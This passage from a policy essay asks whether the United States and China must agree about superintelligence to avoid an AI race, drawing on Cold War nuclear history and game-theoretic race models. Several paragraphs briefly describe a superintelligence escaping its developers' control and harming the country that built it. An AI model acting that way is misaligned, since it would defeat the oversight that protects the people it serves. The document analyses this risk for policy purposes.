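McNamara made his case again over lunch that June, when President Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by it. According to Read (1967), in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin said that offensive weapons were the real problem and that he would agree only if the talks covered both offensive and defensive weapons. McNamara replied that he was proposing that. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that two days later Kosygin was still objecting that the Americans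 wanted to discuss only defensive systems. He also wanted to settle Vietnam and the Middle East first.

Some of this was misunderstanding. In August an American diplomat in Moscow asked the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, what had gone wrong, and reported his answer in a letter (National Security Archive, 1967). Dobrynin thought the large audience at lunch had inhibited McNamara, who never finished anyway because the party broke up. He also hinted at a long argument inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of a deal could raise technical objections that a diplomat could not answer.

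Washington was divided too. Paul Nitze, then Secretary of the Navy, told a meeting in February 1966 that American nuclear superiority did not add to instability, and the biographical chapter *Preponderance Lost* reports that he wanted any arms deal to guarantee that superiority. McNamara himself had to compromise by including a partial exception in his San Francisco speech, the most famous statement of assured destruction. Nearly seven weeks before the speech, Rostow (1967) told the president in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that it would announce a thin missile defence against China, which would also give American missiles some protection from a Soviet attack.

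In 1972 the two governments nevertheless signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted each of them to two small defensive sites. Nina Tannenwald, writing in the roundtable that Gavin introduced, says that the treaty codified mutual vulnerability. McNamara's reasoning may have persuaded Moscow by then, perhaps with help from unofficial meetings of scientists such as the Pugwash conferences, but a Soviet leader could also have wanted the treaty for simpler reasons. Kosygin had already complained in London that ABM systems were very costly, and a state that feared losing a technological race in missile defence would gain from calling it off. The treaty is therefore good evidence that both governments preferred limits, but much weaker evidence that they did so for the same reasons. It lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush abandoned it to pursue missile defence.

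### Did the weapons impose their own logic?

Jervis thought that leaders did not need to be good theorists, because the effects of nuclear weapons made the essential point obvious. Nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, even in the modest sense of ending up better off than if they had made the concessions that would have avoided it. Britain and France did win the Second World War in this sense, since they came out poorer but a Nazi victory would have been worse. A nuclear war could also destroy both countries within hours, too quickly for either to sue for peace once the costs became clear, and a small clash could grow into one without anybody wanting it. Jervis argued that these dangers make sensible leaders cautious in a crisis, whichever side has more warheads.

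An obvious problem with the theory, according to Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), is that the superpowers "don't appear to have believed it." Between 1969 and 1979 American governments bought weapons accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, worked periodically on missile and civil defence, and planned for a long nuclear war that they hoped to win by ordinary military standards. A government sure of stalemate would have seen little point in any of this. Arms control didn't stop the competition either. The American defence secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that an attraction of cruise missiles was that they "increase the problems of verification," in a conversation from Green's book that Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues highlight in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021).

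Green argues that the stalemate was delicate. New technology might have let one side find and destroy the other's forces, so each side had reason to keep looking for an advantage and to fear that its rival would find one first. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reach a similar conclusion in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). D'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, places them among critics who regard the theory of the nuclear revolution more as advice from academics than as an account of what leaders did.

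Defenders of the theory have several answers. Perkovich, in a review of *The Revolution That Failed*, thinks Green attacks a straw man, since few of the theory's adherents expected all competition to cease. Charles Glaser, in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, doubts that the balance was so delicate and suspects that military interests helped drive the arms race. Green replies that the archives mostly show civilian leaders making the decisions. Jervis's own explanation, as Tannenwald recounts it, was that officials kept applying ideas from before the bomb, and that some wanted superiority only because they believed the Russians took it seriously. If so, second-order beliefs drove part of the arms race, and an official could have contributed to it while privately agreeing with Jervis.

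Green seems to be right that governments did not act as if they were content with stalemate, but his evidence is mostly about buying weapons rather than starting wars. As Fiona Cunningham points out in the same roundtable, Green does not dispute that nuclear advantages fail to decide crises. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of work by Green, Lieber and Press, and two other recent authors, concludes that their work still supports the idea that fear of unintended escalation restrains nuclear-armed rivals. The superpowers competed mostly over π, the chance of disarming the other side, or over the share of a retaliatory strike that would get through. Hardly anyone in power thought that a full retaliatory strike would be bearable.

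The premise that deterrence worked because leaders shared an understanding of the bomb holds only in a weak form. American and Soviet leaders both expected that a nuclear war would ruin their own country and that the other side would probably retaliate. But they had no common estimate of the damage or theory of deterrence, and they disagreed, between governments and within them, about whether nuclear superiority and missile defence were worth having.

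The Cold War offers only limited reassurance to people who hope that AI policy can manage without agreement. Estimates of the damage from a nuclear war ranged roughly from hundreds of millions of deaths to the end of civilisation, and by the 1960s no leader of either superpower seems to have regarded the hydrogen bomb as an ordinary explosive. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what would have happened if conceptions of the bomb had been "vastly different", but Cold War views never differed as much as those of officials who compare AI to electricity and officials who expect it to cause extinction.

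Luck also makes the history hard to interpret. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% in every year of the Cold War, the chance of getting through forty years without one would have been 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. At 1% a year it would have been 67%, and at 5% about 13%. Forty years without nuclear war are therefore evidence against a very high annual risk, but they are consistent with both a dependable system and one that would fail every fifty years on average. Peace may also have had other causes. The political scientist John Mueller thought that the memory of the Second World War would have kept the great powers from fighting even without nuclear weapons. Jervis replied that most people in the defeated Axis countries survived and many prospered, which nobody could count on after a nuclear war.

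Understanding the danger of nuclear war did not remove it. *The Nuclear Seduction* argues that leaders on both sides seem to have known that a nuclear war would devastate both societies and were sometimes willing to risk one anyway. Kennedy's understanding of the stakes could make him careful, but it could not prevent accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error. When Kennedy learned of it, Jervis relates, he said, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word."

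### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

There has been no demonstration of superintelligence comparable to an atomic explosion. In 1949 British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters. Even then, according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials refused to believe that the US monopoly was over until they had seen more intelligence. The essay suggests that any comparable instrument is unlikely to detect the first superintelligence. People may come to recognise it gradually, and argue about it as they do. After August 1945 nobody could reasonably doubt that the atomic bomb was real, but an official who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could reasonably keep that view until very late.

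In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers this uncertain period the most dangerous, because states will be guessing at what their rivals can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, since it would align everyone's expectations sooner. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects speed to make developers cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also assumes that the arrival of AGI will clear up the confusion. If people recognise AGI only gradually, the ambiguous period could last well after the systems become dangerous.

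AI also lacks an agreed unit of damage. Nuclear planners disagreed about whether to count fire damage, but they could argue about what the same megaton would do to the same city, and diplomats could write a treaty that limited the number of interceptors. No one can say how many deaths, or how much military power, a given amount of computing will produce. According to the Modern War Institute essay, assessments of whether more computing will keep improving performance seem to shift almost monthly. McNamara could tell his audience that 400 weapons were enough, but a defence minister today could not say how large a lead in AI would overpower a rival, or whether any lead would.

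The deepest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that the danger may come from the builder's own system. A nuclear weapon has no aims, and people control it by controlling other people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. A superintelligence that escaped its developers could ruin the country that built it without any action by an enemy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares the dangers of AI to the uncertain cascade of effects in a nuclear winter rather than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. The article is more about present-day social disruption than superintelligence, but the comparison also suits loss of control, because the harm would come back to the state that acted, just as smoke from a successful first strike could starve the attacker.

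This changes whose beliefs matter. Under MAD, a leader who takes the danger lightly still faces an enemy arsenal, and needs only to believe that the enemy would use it. With loss of control, restraint has to come from I, the harm the builder expects to bring on itself, and a leader who is confident of keeping control will set I close to zero however frightened the rival is. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, states will race even at a high risk of catastrophe, because every country shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. This assumes leaders fear defeat at least as much as extinction, which not all of them will. But where one government thinks its own system is safe and another is terrified of it, the frightened government can restrain the confident one only by persuading, paying or threatening it, and the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose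 is such a threat.

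## How differing beliefs change the incentives to race

Persuading, paying or threatening a rival takes resources, so it matters how much a government must fear advanced AI before it holds back voluntarily, and whether it will still hold back when its rival is unafraid. The simplest model of this choice comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into safety.

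Neither country knows what the other will choose, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a prize A, and the other receives B, the benefit of using the winner's AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict. A country can therefore expect the following.

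| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, a country gains G = (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too. The cost c does not affect this gain, because the rival has already imposed that cost on everyone. If the rival holds back, the country gains only G − c by accelerating, because it would be bringing the cost on itself.

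When G is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the rival does, but if both accelerate, each ends up worse off by c than if both had held back. When c is larger than G, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best to make the same choice it expects the other to make.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the United States and China see the same prize and the same risk, so the two countries will race if they agree that the prize outweighs the risk, and could cooperate if they agree on the reverse. The researchers leave to future work the case that worries Ó hÉigeartaigh, in which the two countries disagree.

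### When only one government is afraid

The following example lets the countries disagree about the risk. Its numbers are invented and are not a RAND result. Let x = 0.3, A = 10 and B = 2, so that G = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A cautious country puts c at 3, and a confident country puts it at 1. Each country then values the four outcomes using its own estimate of the risk.

| | Cautious country (c = 3) | Confident country (c = 1) |
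|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Both accelerate | 3 | 5 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 1.4 | 3.4 |

One government's lack of fear is enough to make both countries race. The confident country gets a higher payoff from accelerating whether the cautious country holds back (6.6 versus 6) or accelerates (5 versus 3.4). The cautious country would hold back if its rival did. But if it understands how the confident country sees things, it will expect a race and join in, because its payoff is then 3 rather than 1.4.

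Yet each country would still prefer that neither raced. By their own estimates, mutual restraint gives each country 6, while mutual racing gives the cautious country 3 and the confident country 5. Both would therefore benefit from an enforced agreement, and neither would have to change its mind about the risk. Enforcement would be necessary because the confident country could gain 0.6 by cheating undetected. The confident country would also accept fewer burdens to secure a deal, because it would gain only 1 from it, compared with 3 for the cautious country.

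Whether two governments race depends less on how far apart their estimates of c are than on whether both are above 1.6. If one government puts c at 2 and another at 200, they disagree by a factor of a hundred, but each will hold back if it trusts the other to. Governments that put c at 1.5 and 1.7 nearly agree, but they will race because one estimate is below 1.6. If both estimates are below 1.6, the governments will race whether they agree or not.

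Even two cautious countries need some confidence in each other. If a country puts the chance that its rival will hold back at h, it does better by holding back too only when h is greater than G/c. For the cautious country in the example, that means a chance above 1.6/3, or about 53%. The threshold would fall to 10% at c = 16 and rise to 80% at c = 2, so the more a country fears the race, the less it has to trust its rival before holding back makes sense. Abraham and colleagues therefore want any coordination to rest on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

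### Doubting the prize and doubting the date

A government that is sceptical about superintelligence may doubt any of the quantities in this model, and its incentives depend on which one it doubts. If it sees no advantage in coming first, then A = B and G is zero. It may think AGI would be worth little to anybody, or that it would be valuable but rivals would copy it within months. Either way, it has no reason to race, and even a slight downside to racing is enough to make it hold back if its rival does. Abraham and colleagues also mention that latecomers might do better than the leader, which would be a reason to wait.

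A government that doubts there is much to gain from winning the AI race is therefore a fairly safe rival for a cautious government. James Fearon partly shares this doubt, since he thinks AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. But a government that agreed with him might still want to be first for economic reasons.

Doubt about when AGI will arrive has a different effect. In each round of the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. When that happens, the countries collect ordinary returns from the progress they have made and play again. A country that keeps the same pace throughout can expect to collect those returns p/(1 − p) times before AGI arrives.

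Suppose the cautious country, with c still at 3, would add 0.5 to its ordinary returns in every round by accelerating alone. When AGI arrives, it will lose 1.4 for having accelerated, the difference between 6 and 4.6. If p = 0.5, it expects to collect ordinary returns only once, and an extra 0.5 does not make up for the loss, so it holds back. If p = 0.95, it expects to collect them 19 times, and the extra returns total 9.5, so it accelerates.

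The country considers AGI equally valuable and equally dangerous in both cases, and has changed its mind only about how soon AGI will come. Ó hÉigeartaigh described such officials, who back much of the race to stay ahead in a "normal" technology. They may be harder to bring into an agreement than the confident country was. If faster development by both sides would make each 0.5 richer per round than mutual restraint, a country with p = 0.95 expects 9.5 in extra returns from a joint race, against a cost of 3. It therefore prefers the race to any treaty that slows AI in general. It would object less to a treaty that restrained only the steps towards AGI, provided that inspectors could tell them apart from work on ordinary products.

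The result depends on p staying the same in every round, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A real government might notice AGI getting closer and slow down in time. But by then its rival may have accelerated too, and slowing down alone would no longer be in its interest.

### When the threat of a race restrains

Repetition also lets countries punish each other. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, each country holds back until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. The confident country would certainly race if it had to choose only once. In the repeated game, leaving ordinary returns aside, it gets 6.6 from cheating if AGI arrives before its rival can respond, and 5 if AGI takes longer and both end up racing. If p is the probability that AGI takes longer, the expected payoff from cheating is 6.6 − 1.6p, which is less than the 6 it gets when both hold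 back if p is greater than 0.375.

In the RAND model, a country that thinks the danger is slight will still keep to mutual restraint if it expects its rival to notice cheating and react in time. This is the model's most encouraging result for governments that disagree, but it fails if that country believes AGI is imminent, because its rival would then have no time to respond. The same belief has the opposite effect on a government that fears AGI, giving it less reason to accelerate for the sake of ordinary returns.

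The threat resembles one studied by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose tamper-resistant devices on AI chips that could prove how the chips' owners had used them, and ask whether a state inside such an agreement would cheat. Staying in is worth 1. Winning a race is worth U, and losing one is worth nothing. If P is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and W is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win, the agreement is stable when

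U × (1 − P) × W < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and P = 0.1. A state would then cheat only if it put its chance of winning above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%, and they think that fast detection would keep the real chance nearer to 50%. The answer is sensitive to how much a state wants to win: at U = 2, a 56% chance is enough to justify cheating. Once P exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U = 1.5, no chance of winning is high enough. (Aarne and Petrie give that last threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from their own condition.)

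Aarne and Petrie use the same values for both sides, but governments that disagree would each apply their own. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and valued victory at 3 would cheat if its chance of winning were above 34%. One that put catastrophe at 40% and valued victory at 1.5 would never cheat. The condition probably makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they are, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes a race less frightening and cheating more tempting.

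A later RAND paper gives less reason to expect repetition to encourage cooperation. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other, and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Playing the game repeatedly intensifies the competition, and so does adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. In both this model and the basic RAND model, a large enough shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate.

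### When both governments believe in the prize

In the RAND model, a shared belief in an enormous prize is enough to start a race. If A alone rises from 10 to 100 in the earlier example, G rises from 1.6 to 19.6, and even a country that estimates c at 3 accelerates whatever its rival does. Two countries that share these estimates both accelerate, and each ends up 3 worse off than if both had held back. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that once the market for AGI passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

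Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing suggests that the cost, c, should rise with the value of winning, A. In the RAND model, incentives depend on the size of c relative to A − B, the gap between winning and losing. With x = 0.3, countries can sustain restraint in a single round when c is more than a fifth of that gap. If a government's estimate of the danger grows as fast as its estimate of the prize, its incentives don't change.

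Even a shared fear of catastrophe can speed up a race if each government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the Saviour's Trap. Its model concerns a late stage, at which each side must decide whether to deploy AGI and expects the other to deploy if it waits. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, D the harm that an unsafe system would do to each side, and I the cost of deploying. In a winner-takes-all race, the advantage of going first over letting the rival go first is

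(own chance of safety) × V − I + D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety).

If a government thinks the two systems are equally safe, the last term is zero and D drops out, just as c dropped out of the RAND model once the rival was accelerating. If it thinks its own system is safer, the last term is a "saviour premium" that grows with the size of the disaster.

Suppose, as another invented example, that V and I are both 1 and D is 100. A government that gives each system a 50% chance of being safe has a small reason to wait, because going first is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If it lowers its estimate for the rival's system to 40%, going first is worth 9.5. It then deploys despite expecting a result of −50.5, because it expects −60 if the rival deploys. With the same estimates and D at 1,000, the premium rises from 10 to 100, so the governments that most fear disaster have the strongest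 incentive to deploy first.

The two governments in this trap may agree about the prize, the timing and the scale of the danger, and disagree only about whose system is safer. At least one of them must be wrong. If a survivable accident convinced both that D was higher, they would deploy sooner. In the RAND model, the same news could raise c above G and make restraint possible. The models differ because Abraham and colleagues ask what countries will do before a race begins, when mutual restraint is still an option.

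The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If both governments could wait safely, neither would choose a payoff of −50.5. They race because they believe that nobody can stop the race, and they may believe this partly because they see each other racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds the saviour's reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified building advanced AI, though their stated reasons may not be their actual ones. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Amodei has since called for developers to pace frontier AI so that safety research could catch up, in September 2026, and Altman and Musk soon supported the idea. One would expect this from people who had felt trapped into racing and now saw some chance that their rivals would wait, though supporting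 a pause that has not begun requires little of them.

### Whether slowing down alone makes anyone safer

In both the RAND model and the Saviour's Trap, a country that slows down while its rival races does not reduce the risk its rival creates. In other models, one country can make the world somewhat safer by slowing down alone, so a government that is frightened enough will hold back even if its rival races.

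*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the risk of catastrophe as depending on how the winning state behaved. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15%, while one that paused to maximise safety causes none. The researchers chose the 15% figure using their own judgement after looking at surveys of AI experts. They find four possible "strategic worlds", which depend on how severe a catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leading state is.

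| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | They fear falling behind more than catastrophe, especially when they are neck and neck |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each will pause only if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford caution, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would be so costly that racing offers no worthwhile gain |

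Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is the coordination game. The researchers measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, their formulas give Preemption when the harm is below about 0.8, Trust between about 0.8 and 2.2, and Safe Harmony above that. When the states are more certain that superintelligence is possible, the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. Doubts about feasibility therefore favour restraint in this case, because a state that is unsure whether racing can succeed has less reason to take risks.

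The researchers treat the cost of catastrophe as objective and the same for everyone, and they suggest studying differing beliefs in future work. Applying their formulas to two states that disagree gives a rough idea of what would happen. Suppose the states are evenly matched, uncertainty is moderate, and a confident state puts the cost at 0.5. If its rival puts the cost at 1.5, the rival would pause only if the confident state did too, so both race. If the rival puts the cost at 5, it pauses even though the confident state keeps racing, as in Subversion, except that neither state is ahead.

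By pausing, the frightened state cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%, but it also cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to about 32%. Disagreement makes the world somewhat safer in this case, but it gives the government that dismisses the danger an advantage over the one that takes it more seriously. Voters and generals may not accept that disadvantage for long.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a related conclusion in a different way. In their model, two firms advance their AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the top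 speed of AI development.

If the firms expect disasters at an effective rate below 0.5, racing is the only stable pattern. Between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety research, so two firms that agree exactly about the danger can still race because each expects the other to. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, because the leading firm gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never does. If firms can hide their latest systems for a while, keeping pace with safety research becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival finds out.

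In these models, the leader's beliefs matter more than the laggard's because the leader has the most advanced system and can reduce the danger by slowing down. A laggard far behind can do little except promise not to take advantage. In the RAND model, it doesn't matter which country is frightened, because the two start level and either can create the full danger by accelerating. Nobody has settled whether the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system or from any developer that cuts corners, so it is unclear which kind of model is more realistic.

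### People in a staged race

The models assume players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half.

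Players also earned more immediately by choosing unsafe development. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit that round, while a player who chose unsafe development against a safe rival earned 2.4. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

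Only a player who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Both players knew the maximum, so they had no reason to disagree about the risk, and neither could harm the other by being reckless. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to risk and rivalry, but not how they respond to a rival who sees the risk differently.

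Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often participants chose unsafe development. From the second round on, they chose it 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%, and that a person's taste for gambling would be linked to their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development more often, 64.0% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. But that comparison is less reliable because the researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two.

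Players had an incentive to choose unsafe development, even though the risk of a setback could reach 90%, and they did so more than half the time. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose it could each expect about 7 units, while two who always played safe could each expect 59. But a player who made just one unsafe choice against a rival who always played safe would win outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units. Players therefore had good reason to suspect each other, even when both understood that an all-out race would leave both far worse off.

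The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of a player's next choice. If the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the odds that the player would do so were about 2.4 times as high. The evidence linking falling behind to unsafe choices is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the most detailed analyses, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often after a round in which both players had chosen safe development, but this result was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for each player's opening move. All these findings come from unplanned, exploratory analyses and do not establish cause and effect.

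Copying a reckless rival makes sense in the RAND model because the rival has already exposed both sides to a shared risk. In the experiment, people followed their rivals even though each player's risk was separate. The players were volunteers competing for a few pounds, so governments may act differently. But if officials behave even somewhat similarly, evidence that a rival is holding back may restrain them more than a higher estimate of the danger would. The follow-up study *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same game with frontier language models and found that the models played more extreme strategies and varied less than people did, so simulated players are a doubtful substitute for human ones.

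## What the United States and China know of each other's beliefs

A government that fears superintelligence still has to judge whether its rival fears it too. In the RAND example, a country that put the cost of racing at 3 needed at least a 53% chance that its rival would hold back. Suppose Washington and Beijing both put the cost at 3, but each sees only a 40% chance that the other is worried. Both accelerate, even though they agree about the danger and would prefer mutual restraint, because each is wrong about what the other believes.

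Correcting that mistake may not be enough. Suppose each government learns that the other is afraid, but neither knows that the other has learned this. The United States may then think that China still doubts American fear and will accelerate, and conclude that it should accelerate too. Even if each government knew that the other had learned of its fear, it could doubt that the other knew this, and so on. The doubt disappears completely only when the fear is common knowledge.

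### The email game

"The Electronic Mail Game" (1989), by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, showed how much can depend on those higher levels. The RAND example can take the same form. Suppose America is equally likely to be afraid (c = 3) or unafraid (c = 1), and only America knows which. China is afraid, and this is common knowledge. An unafraid America accelerates regardless of what China does. If America is afraid, its computer automatically sends China a message, China's computer automatically confirms it, America's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

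1. Suppose China receives nothing. Either America is unafraid (a 50% chance) or it is afraid and its message went missing (50% × 10% = 5%). The chance that America is unafraid is therefore 50/55, or 91%, so China accelerates.
2. Suppose America is afraid, sends its message and hears nothing back. Either the message went missing (10%) or China's confirmation did (90% × 10% = 9%). China would hold back only in the second case, so the chance of Chinese restraint is at most 9/19, or 47%. America needs 53%, so it accelerates.
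3. Suppose China receives the message, confirms it and hears nothing more. Either the confirmation went missing or America's reply did, and the odds are again 10 to 9. If the confirmation went missing, America is in the position described in step 2 and accelerates. China therefore accelerates too.

The same reasoning applies after the next message and every later one, so both countries accelerate no matter how many messages get through. A more reliable line does not help, because even if only 1% of messages were lost, the odds against restraint would be 100 to 99, and its chance would still be below one half.

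Rubinstein found his result paradoxical because it is hard to believe that someone who had seen seventeen messages go through would still refuse to cooperate. Few officials would follow the chain of reasoning that far. The result also depends on how afraid the countries are. If both put the cost at 16 when afraid, each needs only a 10% chance that the other will hold back. The 47% in step 2 is then more than enough, so a single message can make restraint possible. Governments that greatly fear a race can therefore manage without common knowledge, but those only just afraid enough to hold back may need something close to it.

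Two leaders who make a joint declaration in the same room avoid the problem of lost messages, because each sees the other hear it. But governments can lie about their fear, whereas Rubinstein's computers report it only when it is real. A country that does not fear superintelligence and intends to accelerate still does better if its rival holds back, so it gains by pretending to be afraid. The United States and China each have to consider this possibility when the other's officials warn about superintelligence.

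### Why honest exchange may not produce agreement

Robert Aumann proved in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976) that two rational people who start from the same prior probabilities (the ones they held before seeing any evidence) cannot knowingly disagree. If they have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, those estimates must be equal. They need not show each other their evidence, because each can learn from the other's estimate.

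Suppose the United States and China both start at a 50% chance that advanced AI would escape control, and each runs a secret test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. America's test is alarming and raises its estimate to 80%. China's is reassuring and lowers its estimate to 20%. Once they announce these figures, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel out, and both governments return to 50%.

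If China instead starts at 5%, the same exchange leaves America at 50% and China at 5%, although they have the same evidence and neither has lied or made a mistake. If both tests had been alarming, America would have reached 94% and China 46%. Aumann's theorem gives no reason why the two should start from the same figure.

Differing priors probably account for much of the disagreement about superintelligence. Secret information is unlikely to explain it, since the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed could read the same papers and still disagreed widely about what AI would do to growth. Someone who thinks of AI as the next electricity starts with different assumptions than someone who thinks of it as a new species, and there is no record of past superintelligences to bring their views closer. Better intelligence-sharing between Washington and Beijing would help much less with these disagreements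 than with those that come from secrets.

### When both sides expect to win

Political scientists have asked whether disagreement of this kind can start a war. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) begins from the fact that war harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and a war would do each of them harm worth 0.1. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 0.4 from fighting, and both will prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. But if one thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 60% chance, a situation called mutual optimism, they will insist on at least 0.6 and 0.5. Those shares add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both.

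Fearon asked why states wouldn't simply share their information. He answered that they have reasons to mislead each other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide a weapon because revealing it would let the enemy prepare. Fearon assumed that rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so lasting disagreement had to come from information they kept secret.

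Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in "Mutual Optimism and War" (2007) that secrets alone cannot lead rational states into a war of mutual optimism. If either side can choose peace, a war happens only when both want to fight. The enemy's willingness to fight then suggests that it has encouraging information, which would make a rational leader less confident. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that this result depends on letting either side choose peace on terms that are already fixed, and that mutual optimism can cause war when states have to bargain over the terms. In "Bargaining and the Nature of War" (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam instead allowed the two sides to start from different priors. In their model, states fight because they disagree about how the war will go, and they settle once events on the battlefield have brought their beliefs closer together.

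Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to AI. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments are likely to reach different conclusions about who is stronger. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computer networks. Both governments could go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning, especially if large volumes of AI-generated data put them under time pressure. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI could make miscalculation less likely by giving leaders better information.

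A hidden break-in fits Fearon's account of secrets, because the intruder can't prove it has access without prompting the victim to shut it out. Disagreement about how much AI would matter in a war fits Smith and Stam's account better, because no two powers have fought such a war, so each can rely on its own theory.

Fey and Ramsay's result is little reassurance about a race, because one country can start a race without the other's consent. Optimism can also make a treaty unattractive. The confident country in the RAND example, which put the cost of racing at 1, would have welcomed an enforced agreement because it expected only even odds of winning an all-out race. If it expects a 70% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6, more than the 6 from mutual restraint, and it will refuse even an agreement that nobody could break. Two governments can both be this optimistic,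 although at least one must be wrong. A government that put the cost at 3 would refuse only if it expected a better than 87.5% chance of winning.

### What people in China write about superintelligence

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI pursuing aims that people neither expected nor wanted, and so put humanity's existence at risk. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese reactions on the forum LessWrong. Other readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. The article's Chinese term, 智能爆发, can mean runaway self-improvement,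 as "intelligence explosion" does in English, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

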